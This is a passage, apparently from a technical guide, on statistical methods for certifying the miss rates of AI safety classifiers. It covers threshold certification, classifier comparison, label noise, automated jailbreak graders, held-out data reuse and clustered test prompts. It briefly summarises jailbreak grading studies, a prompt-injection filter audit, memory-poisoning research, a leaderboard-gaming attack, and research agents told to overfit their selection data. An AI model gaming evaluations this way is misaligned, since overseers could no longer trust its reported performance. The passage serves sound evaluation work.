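The Neyman–Pearson algorithm handles one score and one error rate. A cascade has two thresholds, and its developer may want to limit both misses and false positives. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each possible setting of the thresholds against the null hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the target α. For misses, the p-value is the probability of seeing as few as were observed, or fewer, if the true miss rate were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting meets the target.

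Testing many settings gives bad ones more chances to pass, so the procedure has to limit the probability of certifying any bad setting to δ, here 5%. One way is to test each setting at level δ divided by the number of settings. Another is fixed sequence testing, in which the developer orders the settings before seeing the data, usually from most to least cautious, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

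Suppose a classifier misses 3, 6, 11, 15 and 24 of the 2,000 harmful examples at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. For a target miss rate of 1%, the p-value is about 2% at 0.3, which passes, and about 16% at 0.4, which fails. Fixed sequence testing therefore certifies the first three thresholds, and the developer would probably choose 0.3 because it flags the fewest benign texts of the three. Dividing δ by five instead would allow only 9 misses and rule out 0.3.

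With 95% probability, every certified setting meets the target. The developer can therefore choose among them by any criterion, even one measured on the same data. To control two error rates, the developer certifies only settings that pass a test for each. If the procedure certifies no settings, the developer needs a better classifier, more data or a looser target.

#### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker promise that permits a higher threshold. Their method chooses the least cautious setting at which

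( n·R̂ + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂ is the average loss on the held-out examples and B is the largest possible loss on one example. For misses, B is 1 and the rule becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 2,000 harmful examples and a target of 1%, it allows 19 misses.

The proof adds the next harmful example to the 2,000. Because the rule already counts this example as a miss, the average loss over all 2,001 examples is at most α whatever the new one is. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 2,001, so its expected loss is also at most α. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling.

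*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this expectation averages over both the held-out data and the new example. A developer has only one held-out set, and the threshold chosen from it may have a true miss rate above the target. The next table uses the binomial distribution to compare the methods for 2,000 harmful examples, a 1% target and scores without ties.

| Method | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
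|---|---|---|---|
| Match the measured rate | 20 | 1.05% | 56% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 1.00% | 47% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 12 | 0.65% | 4% |

Learn then Test would also allow at most 12 misses if it used fixed sequence testing and an exact p-value.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels the program missed. They used 1,000 images to set the threshold, with a target loss of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above 10%. Some of this variation came from the test set, which had only 781 images.

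The loss must also be monotone, meaning that it never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. Misses meet this condition because lowering a threshold never catches fewer harmful texts. The share of flags that are wrong does not, because it can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their algorithm's expected loss can then be close to the maximum. One remedy is to replace each example's loss with its highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, though this is wasteful if the loss often rises and falls. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss, which gives a lower curve but omits the allowance for a finite sample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts, showing first that monotone losses make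 the algorithm stable and then that stability controls the risk. Other stable algorithms can therefore have a guarantee without monotone losses.

A developer who will set one threshold and keep it for months should probably prefer Neyman–Pearson or Learn then Test, because conformal risk control limits only the average miss rate over possible held-out sets, and the threshold actually chosen could still be bad. Conformal risk control suits a system that often resets its threshold with fresh data better, because high and low miss rates tend to balance out over many resets.

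### Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

Suppose classifier A misses 30 of the 2,000 harmful examples and classifier B misses 18. The data may be enough to tell them apart even though the exact intervals for their miss rates, 1.0% to 2.1% and 0.5% to 1.4%, overlap. Both classifiers saw the same examples, and those that both miss or both catch don't help show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the examples on which exactly one of them errs.

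If b examples are misses for A alone and c are misses for B alone, the difference between the measured miss rates is (b − c)/n. When the true miss rates are equal, each of these b + c examples is equally likely to be A's miss or B's, like the toss of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is therefore

2·P[ Bin(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c) ],

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. If both classifiers miss the same 15 texts, A alone misses 15 more and B alone misses 3. The p-value is 0.0075, which is strong evidence that B is better. If they have no misses in common, the counts are 30 and 18 and the p-value is about 0.11, which is weak evidence. The miss rates are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the two rates leaves out what a reader needs to compare them.

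To reach significance at the 5% level, the test needs at least six examples on which only one classifier errs, even if all six favour the same one. If two versions of a guard differ on only five harmful texts in a set, the test cannot distinguish them at that level, however many texts the set contains.

The developer should run the test separately on harmful and benign examples, since B may catch more harmful texts only because it flags more of everything. The p-value assumes that the developer picked the two classifiers before looking at these results. If the developer used these results to pick the best two of 50, the p-value would need a correction for the other comparisons.

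### When the labels are wrong

These calculations all assume the labels are correct. Wrong labels distort held-out error in the same way as training error. If annotators flip each label with probability η, independently of the classifier's errors, the measured error rate is (1 − 2η)R + η, where R is the true error rate. With 2% of labels wrong and a true error rate of 0.5%, the measured rate is about 2.5%, and four-fifths of the apparent errors are annotator mistakes. More equally noisy data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true rate of 0.5%.

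Label errors distort the measured miss rate more when harmful examples are in the minority. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 held-out examples are truly harmful and annotators flip 2% of all labels. They would label 1,960 harmful examples and 160 benign ones as harmful, 2,120 in total. A perfect classifier would let those 160 benign examples through and appear to have a miss rate of 7.5%, but its measured false-positive rate would be only 0.5%. In random traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the same annotators would be wrong about more than 99% of the requests they labelled harmful.

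A developer who knows η can calculate the true error rate as R = (measured rate − η)/(1 − 2η). This is less useful when η is larger than R. Suppose the developer audits 1,000 labels and finds 20 wrong. The exact interval for η is 1.2% to 3.1%, so a measured error rate of 2.48% is compatible with a true rate between zero and about 1.3%. Allowing for chance in the measured rate would widen that range.

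#### How often automated graders err

Human labelling is slow, so many developers use automated graders to decide whether a jailbreak produced a harmful answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these graders with human labels on two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 prompt-response pairs, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva leaves out refusals, so its 330 responses are harder to judge. People labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Five of the graders used the same language model as a judge, so that differences between them would come mainly from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own fine-tuned classifier.

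The best grader, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. Its error rates of 5–8% are much higher than the miss rates of 1% or less that a developer may want to verify. The prompted judge from JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva, but its precision was only 64.7%.

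The published percentages for that judge imply that it labelled 85 responses as successful jailbreaks, of which 30 were failures, and that it missed 18 real successes. Its estimate of the attack success rate, 26%, is fairly close to the true 22% because its two kinds of error partly cancel. The errors do not cancel when a developer uses the judge's verdicts as labels to test a classifier. A perfect classifier would let through the 30 failures labelled as successes, and so would appear to miss 35% of the harmful responses. With labels from JADES, it would appear to miss 13%.

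Rare successes are especially hard to measure. On JailMeter-Eva, the JADES grader counted 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes. If an attack succeeded 1% of the time, a grader with the same error rates would report about 4.8%. Its false-positive rate could be much lower on responses that are easy to judge, such as short refusals or answers a guard stopped after a few words. A developer therefore has to check the grader on the kind of output it will grade.

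Mu's study is a single-author preprint and covers only English. The JADES grader and the JailbreakQR dataset come from the same research, which may favour JADES on that dataset, though JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva. The human labels are imperfect too. Three annotators labelled each pair in JailbreakQR, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.823, where 1 is perfect.

#### Checking the labels that matter

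A developer can relabel only the examples on which the classifier and the labels disagree. In the example with 2% wrong labels and a true error rate of 0.5%, that is about 248 of the 10,000 examples. Careful reviewers who examine these without seeing which verdict came from the classifier will find about 49 of its 50 real errors. They will miss the other one because the label is wrong too, so it agrees with the classifier. When comparing two classifiers, the developer can check just the examples on which they differ, which in McNemar's test might be as few as 18.

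This shortcut relies on the classifier and the labels making their mistakes independently. If the developer trained the classifier on verdicts from the same grader that labelled the held-out data, the two may share many mistakes, which would make the measured error rate too low. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the examples on which the classifier and the labels agree. If 299 such examples contain no mistakes, the rate of shared mistakes is below 1% with 95% confidence, but that limit is still twice the 0.5% error rate the developer is trying to measure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 examples with no mistakes.

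## Choosing the best of many on held-out data

The candidate with the lowest measured error on the selection set probably scored that well partly by luck, so its measured error is lower on average than its true error. This is called selection bias.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates the effect with 50 programs that are each correct about 86% of the time. On 200 test cases, a single score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, and the best of 50 independent scores averages 91.2%. In the paper's constructed example, the winner scores 92.0% on the 200 cases used to choose it and 86.0% on 200 unused ones. An ordinary 95% interval around the 92.0% runs from 88.0% to 95.5%. It excludes the true accuracy because it allows for chance in one sample but not for choosing the best of 50 scores.

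Larger samples reduce the bias, but it can still be large compared with a small error rate. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true miss rate of 1% and make their errors independently. On 2,000 harmful examples, each would miss 20 on average, but the best would miss only about 11. The developer would report a miss rate of about 0.5%, half the true rate.

### A margin that covers every candidate

The union bound corrects for the choice by giving each of k candidates an equal share, δ/k, of the permitted failure probability. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin becomes

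ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured error is within ε of its risk, so this also holds for the chosen one. The table gives the margin ε for 10,000 held-out examples and the number of examples needed for a margin of one percentage point, both at 95% confidence.

| Candidates | Margin with 10,000 examples (points) | Examples for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
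| 1 | 1.4 | 18,445 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 38,005 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 87,522 |

The margin depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, so going from a thousand candidates to a million adds 0.7 points to it.

The miss rate depends on only 2,000 examples, so its margin for 50 candidates is 4.4 points. Exact binomial limits are again much tighter. If the winner misses 20 harmful examples, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1.9%, compared with 1.45% for a classifier the developer named in advance.

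As with SRM, the chosen candidate's risk exceeds that of the best available candidate by at most twice the margin ε, or 3.9 percentage points with 50 candidates and 10,000 examples.

The developer could use all 10,000 examples for selection and rely on the union bound, or keep half of them for a final test. With 50 candidates, the margin on the winner's risk is almost the same: 1.95 points from the union bound and 1.92 from a final test on 5,000 examples. The two margins are equal at 2/δ candidates, which is 40 at 95% confidence. The final test gives the narrower margin when there are more candidates than that, while the union bound on all the data gives a narrower margin and a better comparison of the candidates when there are fewer. The final test also doesn't require counting the candidates, which is often difficult.

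### Thresholds and near-duplicates

Developers often leave thresholds out when they count the candidates they compared on held-out data. Suppose thresholds of 0.60 and 0.62 have the same true error, and six held-out texts have scores between them. If four of the six are benign, raising the threshold to 0.62 removes four false positives and adds two misses. The higher threshold then makes two fewer errors on the held-out data, although the lower one could easily do better on the next six such texts.

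Published intervals do not always allow for this. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). It gives 95% intervals for results on 5,000 records but states that they do not account for the fitted thresholds.

The correction for trying many thresholds can be small, because neighbouring thresholds disagree only about the few texts that score between them. For one scoring program, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in the measured miss rate at every threshold at once, with the same margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold. With 2,000 harmful examples, that margin is 3.0 points, even if the developer tries a thousand thresholds. For ten programs, each with any number of thresholds, it is 3.9 points. The margin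 would be 5.7 points if the developer treated ten programs at a thousand thresholds each as 10,000 unrelated candidates.

The narrower exact interval is valid only for one threshold fixed in advance. After sweeping over several thresholds, the developer still needs a correction, such as the one in Learn then Test, or fresh examples.

Other candidates that resemble each other also produce less selection bias than their number suggests. If two judge prompts give the same verdict on 99% of texts, luck can separate their scores only through the other 1%. Fifty identical copies of one classifier would produce no selection bias, but the union bound would still give a margin of 1.9 points, because it adds the candidates' failure probabilities as if no two could fail on the same sample. That margin is valid but wider than necessary.

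### When earlier results shape later candidates

The plain union bound requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the held-out results. In practice, a developer tests a prompt, sees a high miss rate, rewords the prompt and tests it again on the same examples. The new prompt depends on those examples because the developer wrote it in response to the first result. This is called adaptive reuse, and it means that a margin based on the number of prompts the developer tested is no longer valid.

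Counting the classifiers tested can badly understate the gap between accuracy on held-out examples and accuracy on new ones, as an extension of the earlier example of lucky guessers shows. Suppose 1,001 programs guess at random. The developer tests them on 10,000 held-out examples, reverses the answers of every program that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 1,001. Direct calculation shows that the vote is right on about 60% of the held-out examples but only 50% of new ones. The developer has tested 1,002 classifiers, including the vote. The margin for a fixed list of that length would be 2.3 points, but the actual gap is about 10 points.

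The bound fails because the vote was not on a list fixed in advance. The developer could have reversed any of 2^1,001 combinations of programs, and the held-out results determined which combination was used in the final classifier. A union bound over all the possible votes is valid, but its margin is 18.7 points.

The sample needed generally grows much faster with the number of candidates when held-out data is reused adaptively. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarises the theory for a fixed accuracy. If k candidates are fixed in advance, the number of examples needed grows like log k. If each candidate may depend on earlier answers and the developer wants an accurate score for all of them, even the best method needs a sample that grows like √k in the worst case. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

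### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 reduce the damage by limiting what the developer learns from each test. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which a program stands between the developer and the held-out data:

1. The developer sets a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and a budget.
2. For each new candidate, the program calculates the error on the training set and on the held-out set.
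3. If the two errors differ by less than the tolerance, adjusted by a small random amount, the program returns the training error.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out error with random noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A candidate with error rates of 3.0% on training data and 3.2% on held-out data would usually get the answer 3.0%. The developer could have calculated that figure from the training data alone, so the answer reveals very little about the held-out data. The noise ensures that no single held-out example has much influence on any answer, a property called differential privacy. Later candidates therefore cannot depend much on the peculiarities of the held-out sample.

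The budget falls only when a candidate overfits the training set, so a developer can test many simple probes without using much of it. Fine-tuned guard models would use it up faster. If each has almost no training error and a held-out error of 3%, every test reduces the budget.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit models and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The organiser first chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. When a new model arrives, the Ladder measures its held-out error and compares this with the lowest error published so far. If the new error is lower by more than one step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it. Otherwise, it shows the previous lowest error again.

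Each new record is at least one step below the last, so a step of one point allows only about 100 records, however many models people submit. The 1,001 random guessers would probably produce two or three records, which is not enough information to build the misleading vote. Allouah and Duchi note that, for a fixed accuracy, the Ladder needs a test set of the same order of size as one used for a list of models fixed in advance. However, when a model fails to beat the record, its developer learns nothing else about it, not even whether it came close.

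### Research agents with one bit of feedback

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a stricter version of the Ladder on AI research agents, which write training code, run it and decide what to try next. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether its new model had beaten the best so far. Bertran and colleagues set the limits in advance, at 50 attempts and seven improvements.

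The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. If the training data and the agent's random choices are held fixed, each sequence leads to one particular model. That model does not depend on the selection set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, and the other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 attempts. The j-th improvement can therefore arise in at most C(49, j − 1) ways, and its margin is

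ε_j = √( ln(2·C(49, j − 1)/δ_j) / (2n) ), where δ_j = δ/7.

With 5,000 selection examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, which has almost 14 million possible histories. With 10,000, as in the running example, the margins would be 1.7 and 3.3 points. At that size, fifty candidates fixed in advance would have a margin of 1.9 points, so choosing candidates adaptively adds at most 1.4 points.

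The agents worked on eight datasets, covering census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling, and a reward model trained on human preferences between AI answers. On all eight, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full numerical scores. On the five classification datasets, tighter binomial margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points. The measured gaps between scores on the selection set and on untouched data were at most 1.9 points and always within the margins.

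#### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

Another experiment by Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents that see full scores overfit. They argue that overfitting is rare because successful strategies are simple enough to state in a few words. An exploring agent searched for better models in up to several hundred attempts. A second agent then compressed the strategy behind each improvement into a prompt of 64 or 32 tokens, and a third had to rebuild the model from this prompt and the training data, without seeing the selection set or the explorer's code.

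At both lengths, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the explorer's score at 38 of 41 improvements. One language-modelling strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but performed worse at eight. Agents with an empty prompt matched only the explorer's first attempt on the six datasets tested, so the prompts contained useful information.

If a model's success depended on the peculiarities of thousands of selection examples, a 32-token prompt could hardly convey them. The Occam bound rests on the same reasoning, applied here to the selection set. However, the formal guarantee is loose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the margin for a 32-token prompt is 19.8 percentage points, and the guarantee covers only the rebuilt model. The 5% criterion is also too coarse for a safety classifier. A model with 94% accuracy would pass if the rebuilt version reached 89.5%, even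 though the rebuilt version would make nearly twice as many errors.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise the selection score by any means and let them read the selection examples and labels. For several tasks they also reduced the selection set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. The agents then trained on the selection data. For 38 of 102 improvements, the selection score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Agents working from 128-token prompts reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

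These runs show that the test can detect blatant overfitting. They are weaker evidence about an agent that sees only scores and gradually adapts to them, because direct access to the labels makes overfitting much easier. The agents may also have seen some of the public datasets during pretraining, which would give them information about the selection set that did not come through the prompt. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

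### Where reuse did little harm

Ordinary reuse of a large test set with a single score has usually caused less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public leaderboards, which contestants could consult repeatedly, with final rankings on separate data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, then compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

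Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. It added 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a small artificial benchmark, and on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Accuracy did not rise in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, almost always because the same model scored highest on both sets. Choosing on the test set left the ranking of architectures unchanged on three benchmarks and swapped one neighbouring pair on each of the other two.

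Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly. That may be reasonable for someone who only wants to know which architecture is better. The developer of a safety classifier also needs to know the error rate, and a bias of half a percentage point is large when the miss rate is supposed to be 1%.

Their experiment also reused the held-out data only mildly. Random search chooses every combination without looking at earlier results, so the experiment involved selection but no adaptation. A more adaptive search could produce larger gaps. They also point out that the 30 trials were highly correlated and amounted to far fewer independent ones.

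### Where reuse did harm

A self-improving agent repeatedly changes a system and keeps the changes that raise its score. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier of forest types in each of 200 rounds. They used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples in every round to decide which changes to keep, and another 50,000 to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

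With 2,000 examples, simply accepting the best-scoring change gave 75 false improvements in 30 runs, about 19% of all accepted changes. The worst method tested reached 20.7%. With 10,000 examples, the simple method still accepted 71 false improvements. Reusing the held-out set made the record of which changes had helped less reliable, but it hardly harmed the final classifier. With 2,000 examples, scores on the reused set overstated the classifier's total improvement by only 0.4 points, and the real improvement was 7.0 points.

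Sun and colleagues propose a method that reveals to the agent only which change was accepted, if any, and divides the 5% error budget among all possible histories of decisions. It accepted no false improvements and reached almost the same final accuracy as the simple method. Dividing the budget equally among the 1,600 comparisons also prevented false improvements, but with 2,000 examples the total gain was only 2.4 points. This is probably because an equal division leaves 0.003% for each comparison, whereas the new method allows about 0.16% in the first round, when large improvements are easiest to find. Since the equal division also avoided false improvements, the experiment does not show that counting histories was necessary in practice.

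Reuse is also riskier when the feedback covers several criteria. A developer might want separate miss rates for cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm, and false-positive rates for several languages. The best candidate can depend on how the developer weights these rates. Allouah and Duchi show that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because many more candidates can set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals something about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the required sample size still grows like log k. When the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the sample size grows like √k in the worst case, as it does when the developer wants a score for every candidate.

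An attack on four public benchmarks for language models demonstrated the problem. The attacker submitted random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard revealed a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. Another revealed a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. In 49% of trials with the first version and 95% with the second, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

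The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, and its only purpose was to exploit the leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development has a similar effect. But an automated search for judge prompts could easily run thousands of tests, and a developer who supplies the search with error rates for ten categories of harm gives it the kind of feedback that helped the attacker.

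### From many candidates to one tested classifier

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping a final test set out of the search. In the running example, the developer could split the 10,000 held-out examples into a selection set and a final test set, each with 5,000 examples, 1,000 of them harmful.

A developer with thousands of candidates should first use a complexity penalty to shortlist them on training data alone. Screening 10,000 prompts down to 50 lowers the margin on the selection set from 3.6 points to 2.8. The discarded prompts do not count towards the union bound, because the developer discarded them without using the selection set.

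The developer then compares the shortlisted candidates, including all their thresholds, on the selection set. With little data, cross-validation may choose better than a single selection set. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that five-fold cross-validation almost always gave better results on tabular datasets, especially small ones. Their cross-validated version also averaged the predictions of five models, which can raise accuracy by itself, so better selection may explain only part of the gain.

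Adaptive reuse of the selection set is acceptable at this stage. It may lead the developer to a worse candidate, but it cannot invalidate a later test on untouched examples. Giving an automated search only one bit of feedback per attempt reduces the risk of choosing a worse candidate.

Next, the developer freezes the classifier by recording the weights or prompt, the threshold, any text processing and, for a prompted judge, the exact version of the underlying model. The developer should also write down the claim the test is meant to support, such as a miss rate below 2%. Baygin and colleagues recommend keeping a version history and deciding in advance when to open the final test set, so that others can check that no results influenced the design.

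The final test then needs no correction for the number of candidates. If the frozen classifier misses 10 of the 1,000 harmful examples, the exact 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1.7%, whether the developer considered 50 candidates or 50,000.

If the classifier fails, a developer who studies its errors and tries again on the same examples is using the final test set for selection, and needs new data for a valid test. Alternatively, the developer can plan in advance for several attempts, for example up to five, learning only whether each one passed and stopping at the first success. The feedback before any given attempt is then always the same, since all the earlier ones must have failed, so the union bound has to cover only five classifiers. Testing each at 99% confidence keeps the overall confidence at 95%, but raises the upper limit for 10 misses from 1.7% to 2.0%.

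## Held-out examples that are correlated or come from other sources

The exact limits on a miss rate assume that each harmful held-out example is an independent random draw from the prompts the classifier will receive in use. Real test sets often break this assumption. The examples may resemble one another, so that 2,000 of them provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent examples. They may also come from a different distribution, in which case even a perfect measurement describes the wrong population. Using new templates reduces the correlation but doesn't correct for differences between the test set and real traffic.

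### What 2,000 similar prompts are worth

Developers often make harmful test prompts from templates, such as a jailbreak with a blank for the request. A classifier that misses one prompt from a template will probably miss others from it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measures this similarity with the intra-class correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, templates). ρ is 0 when the classifier's results on two prompts from the same template are no more alike than its results on any other two, and 1 when it catches or misses each template as a whole.

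Let σ² be the variance of one prompt's outcome, which is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A cluster of b prompts contains b(b − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds ρσ² to the variance of the cluster's total. That variance is therefore bσ²·[1 + (b − 1)ρ]. Adding up the independent clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured miss rate:

(σ²/n)·[1 + (b − 1)ρ].

For n independent prompts, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Kish proposed for surveys in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

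Suppose the 2,000 harmful prompts in the running example come from 20 templates, 100 from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the prompts provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. If the classifier misses none, using 65 instead of 2,000 in the binomial formula raises the 95% upper limit on its miss rate from 0.15% to about 4.5%. With perfect correlation within each template, the prompts would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the limit would be about 14%.

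Writing more versions of the same templates barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the 2,000 prompts over 400 templates, with five from each, would raise the effective sample size to 909 and lower the limit to 0.33%.

Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, the correlation was 0.171. Its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and its published intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation averaged 0.896, making the whole benchmark equivalent to about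 130 independent questions. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), clustering made almost no difference to the human preference votes because prompts rarely recur. None of these figures concerns a safety classifier's misses, so 0.3 is only a plausible value for the correlation between misses.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt also creates clusters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of prompts that produced a harmful response. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

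### Why the figure is approximate

The design effect describes only variance, but the binomial limit depends on the whole distribution of misses. Kaur therefore calls substituting an effective sample size a heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The resulting limits can differ greatly. The table gives the upper limit after zero misses in 20 templates of 100 prompts each, under three models with the same correlation of 0.3.

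| How misses occur | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| With probability 30%, all prompts in a template share one outcome; otherwise they are independent | 0.2% |
| Template miss rates follow a beta distribution | 1.6% |
| Some templates have a miss rate of about one third, the rest zero | 4.6% |

The heuristic's 4.5% is close to the least favourable of the three. It is hard to tell from a clean test which model fits a given classifier, or how strong the correlation is. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, is an example. The outcome it measured occurred in none of the eligible successful attacks, which came from nine configurations. Because every result was the same, the data could not show how results cluster. The paper therefore counted configurations instead of attacks, which gave an upper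 limit of 33.6% on the outcome's rate.

The same fallback gives the 14% limit for 20 templates, whatever the value of ρ. If we keep one random prompt from each template and the templates are independent, the chance of no misses among those 20 prompts is (1 − p)^20, where p is the true miss rate. The chance of no misses among all 2,000 prompts can't be higher.

When clusters differ in size, using their mean size understates the design effect, because large clusters contain most of the pairs of examples that share a cluster. The nine configurations had between 1 and 30 successful attacks each, with a mean of 15.7. The formula should instead use Σb²/Σb, where b is the number of successful attacks in each configuration, which gives 26.3.

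### Intervals that allow for clusters

If the classifier does miss some prompts, the developer can estimate the uncertainty from the pattern of misses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each cluster to the usual variance. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula is

SE = (1/n)·√( Σ over clusters of (misses in the cluster − expected misses)² ),

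where the expected number is the cluster's size times the overall miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of the 2,000 prompts. The usual standard error is 0.22 percentage points. If all 20 misses fall in one template, the clustered one is 0.97 points. If each template has exactly one miss, it is zero, which is obviously too confident.

Twenty clusters are too few for this formula. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, it puts the real false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12%.

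The developer can instead use resampling, which means drawing whole templates at random with replacement, recalculating the miss rate, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. Drawing single prompts would treat versions of one template as independent. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark, resampled its 43 template families this way to check conclusions drawn from smaller units. Resampling also fails when the test contains no misses, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero.

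Clusters affect thresholds as well as error rates. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined thresholds set on 25,028 scores from 500 questions. The share of cases that a threshold covered ranged from 88.8% to 89.4% when single scores were resampled, and from 87.6% to 90.5%, a range nearly five times as wide, when whole questions were resampled. The Neyman–Pearson algorithm needs at least 299 independent harmful examples to certify a miss rate of 1%, so it cannot certify that rate from 20 templates without further assumptions.

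Near-duplicates need the same treatment, even if they weren't written from an explicit template. The developer can group texts whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) are very close, then either keep one text from each group or treat the group as a cluster. The developer should also keep each group on one side of every split. If versions of one jailbreak appear in both the training data and the final test set, the test measures how well the classifier recognises a jailbreak it was trained on.

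That may be all the developer wants to know. If attackers used only these 20 templates, in equal proportions, then 2,000 randomly filled-in prompts without a miss would limit the miss rate to 0.15%. The design effect applies when the 20 templates stand for a larger population of templates. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues for a similar point, that the need to cluster depends on how the sample was drawn as well as on correlation in the data.

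### A bound for a different distribution

Correlation between held-out examples makes an estimated failure rate less precise, but a change of distribution between testing and use can make the estimate irrelevant. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that accounts for nearly all inputs in use. In that case, no number of clean test results limits the failure rate in use, so any claim about use requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

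Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that makes such an assumption explicit. For every classifier h in a class,

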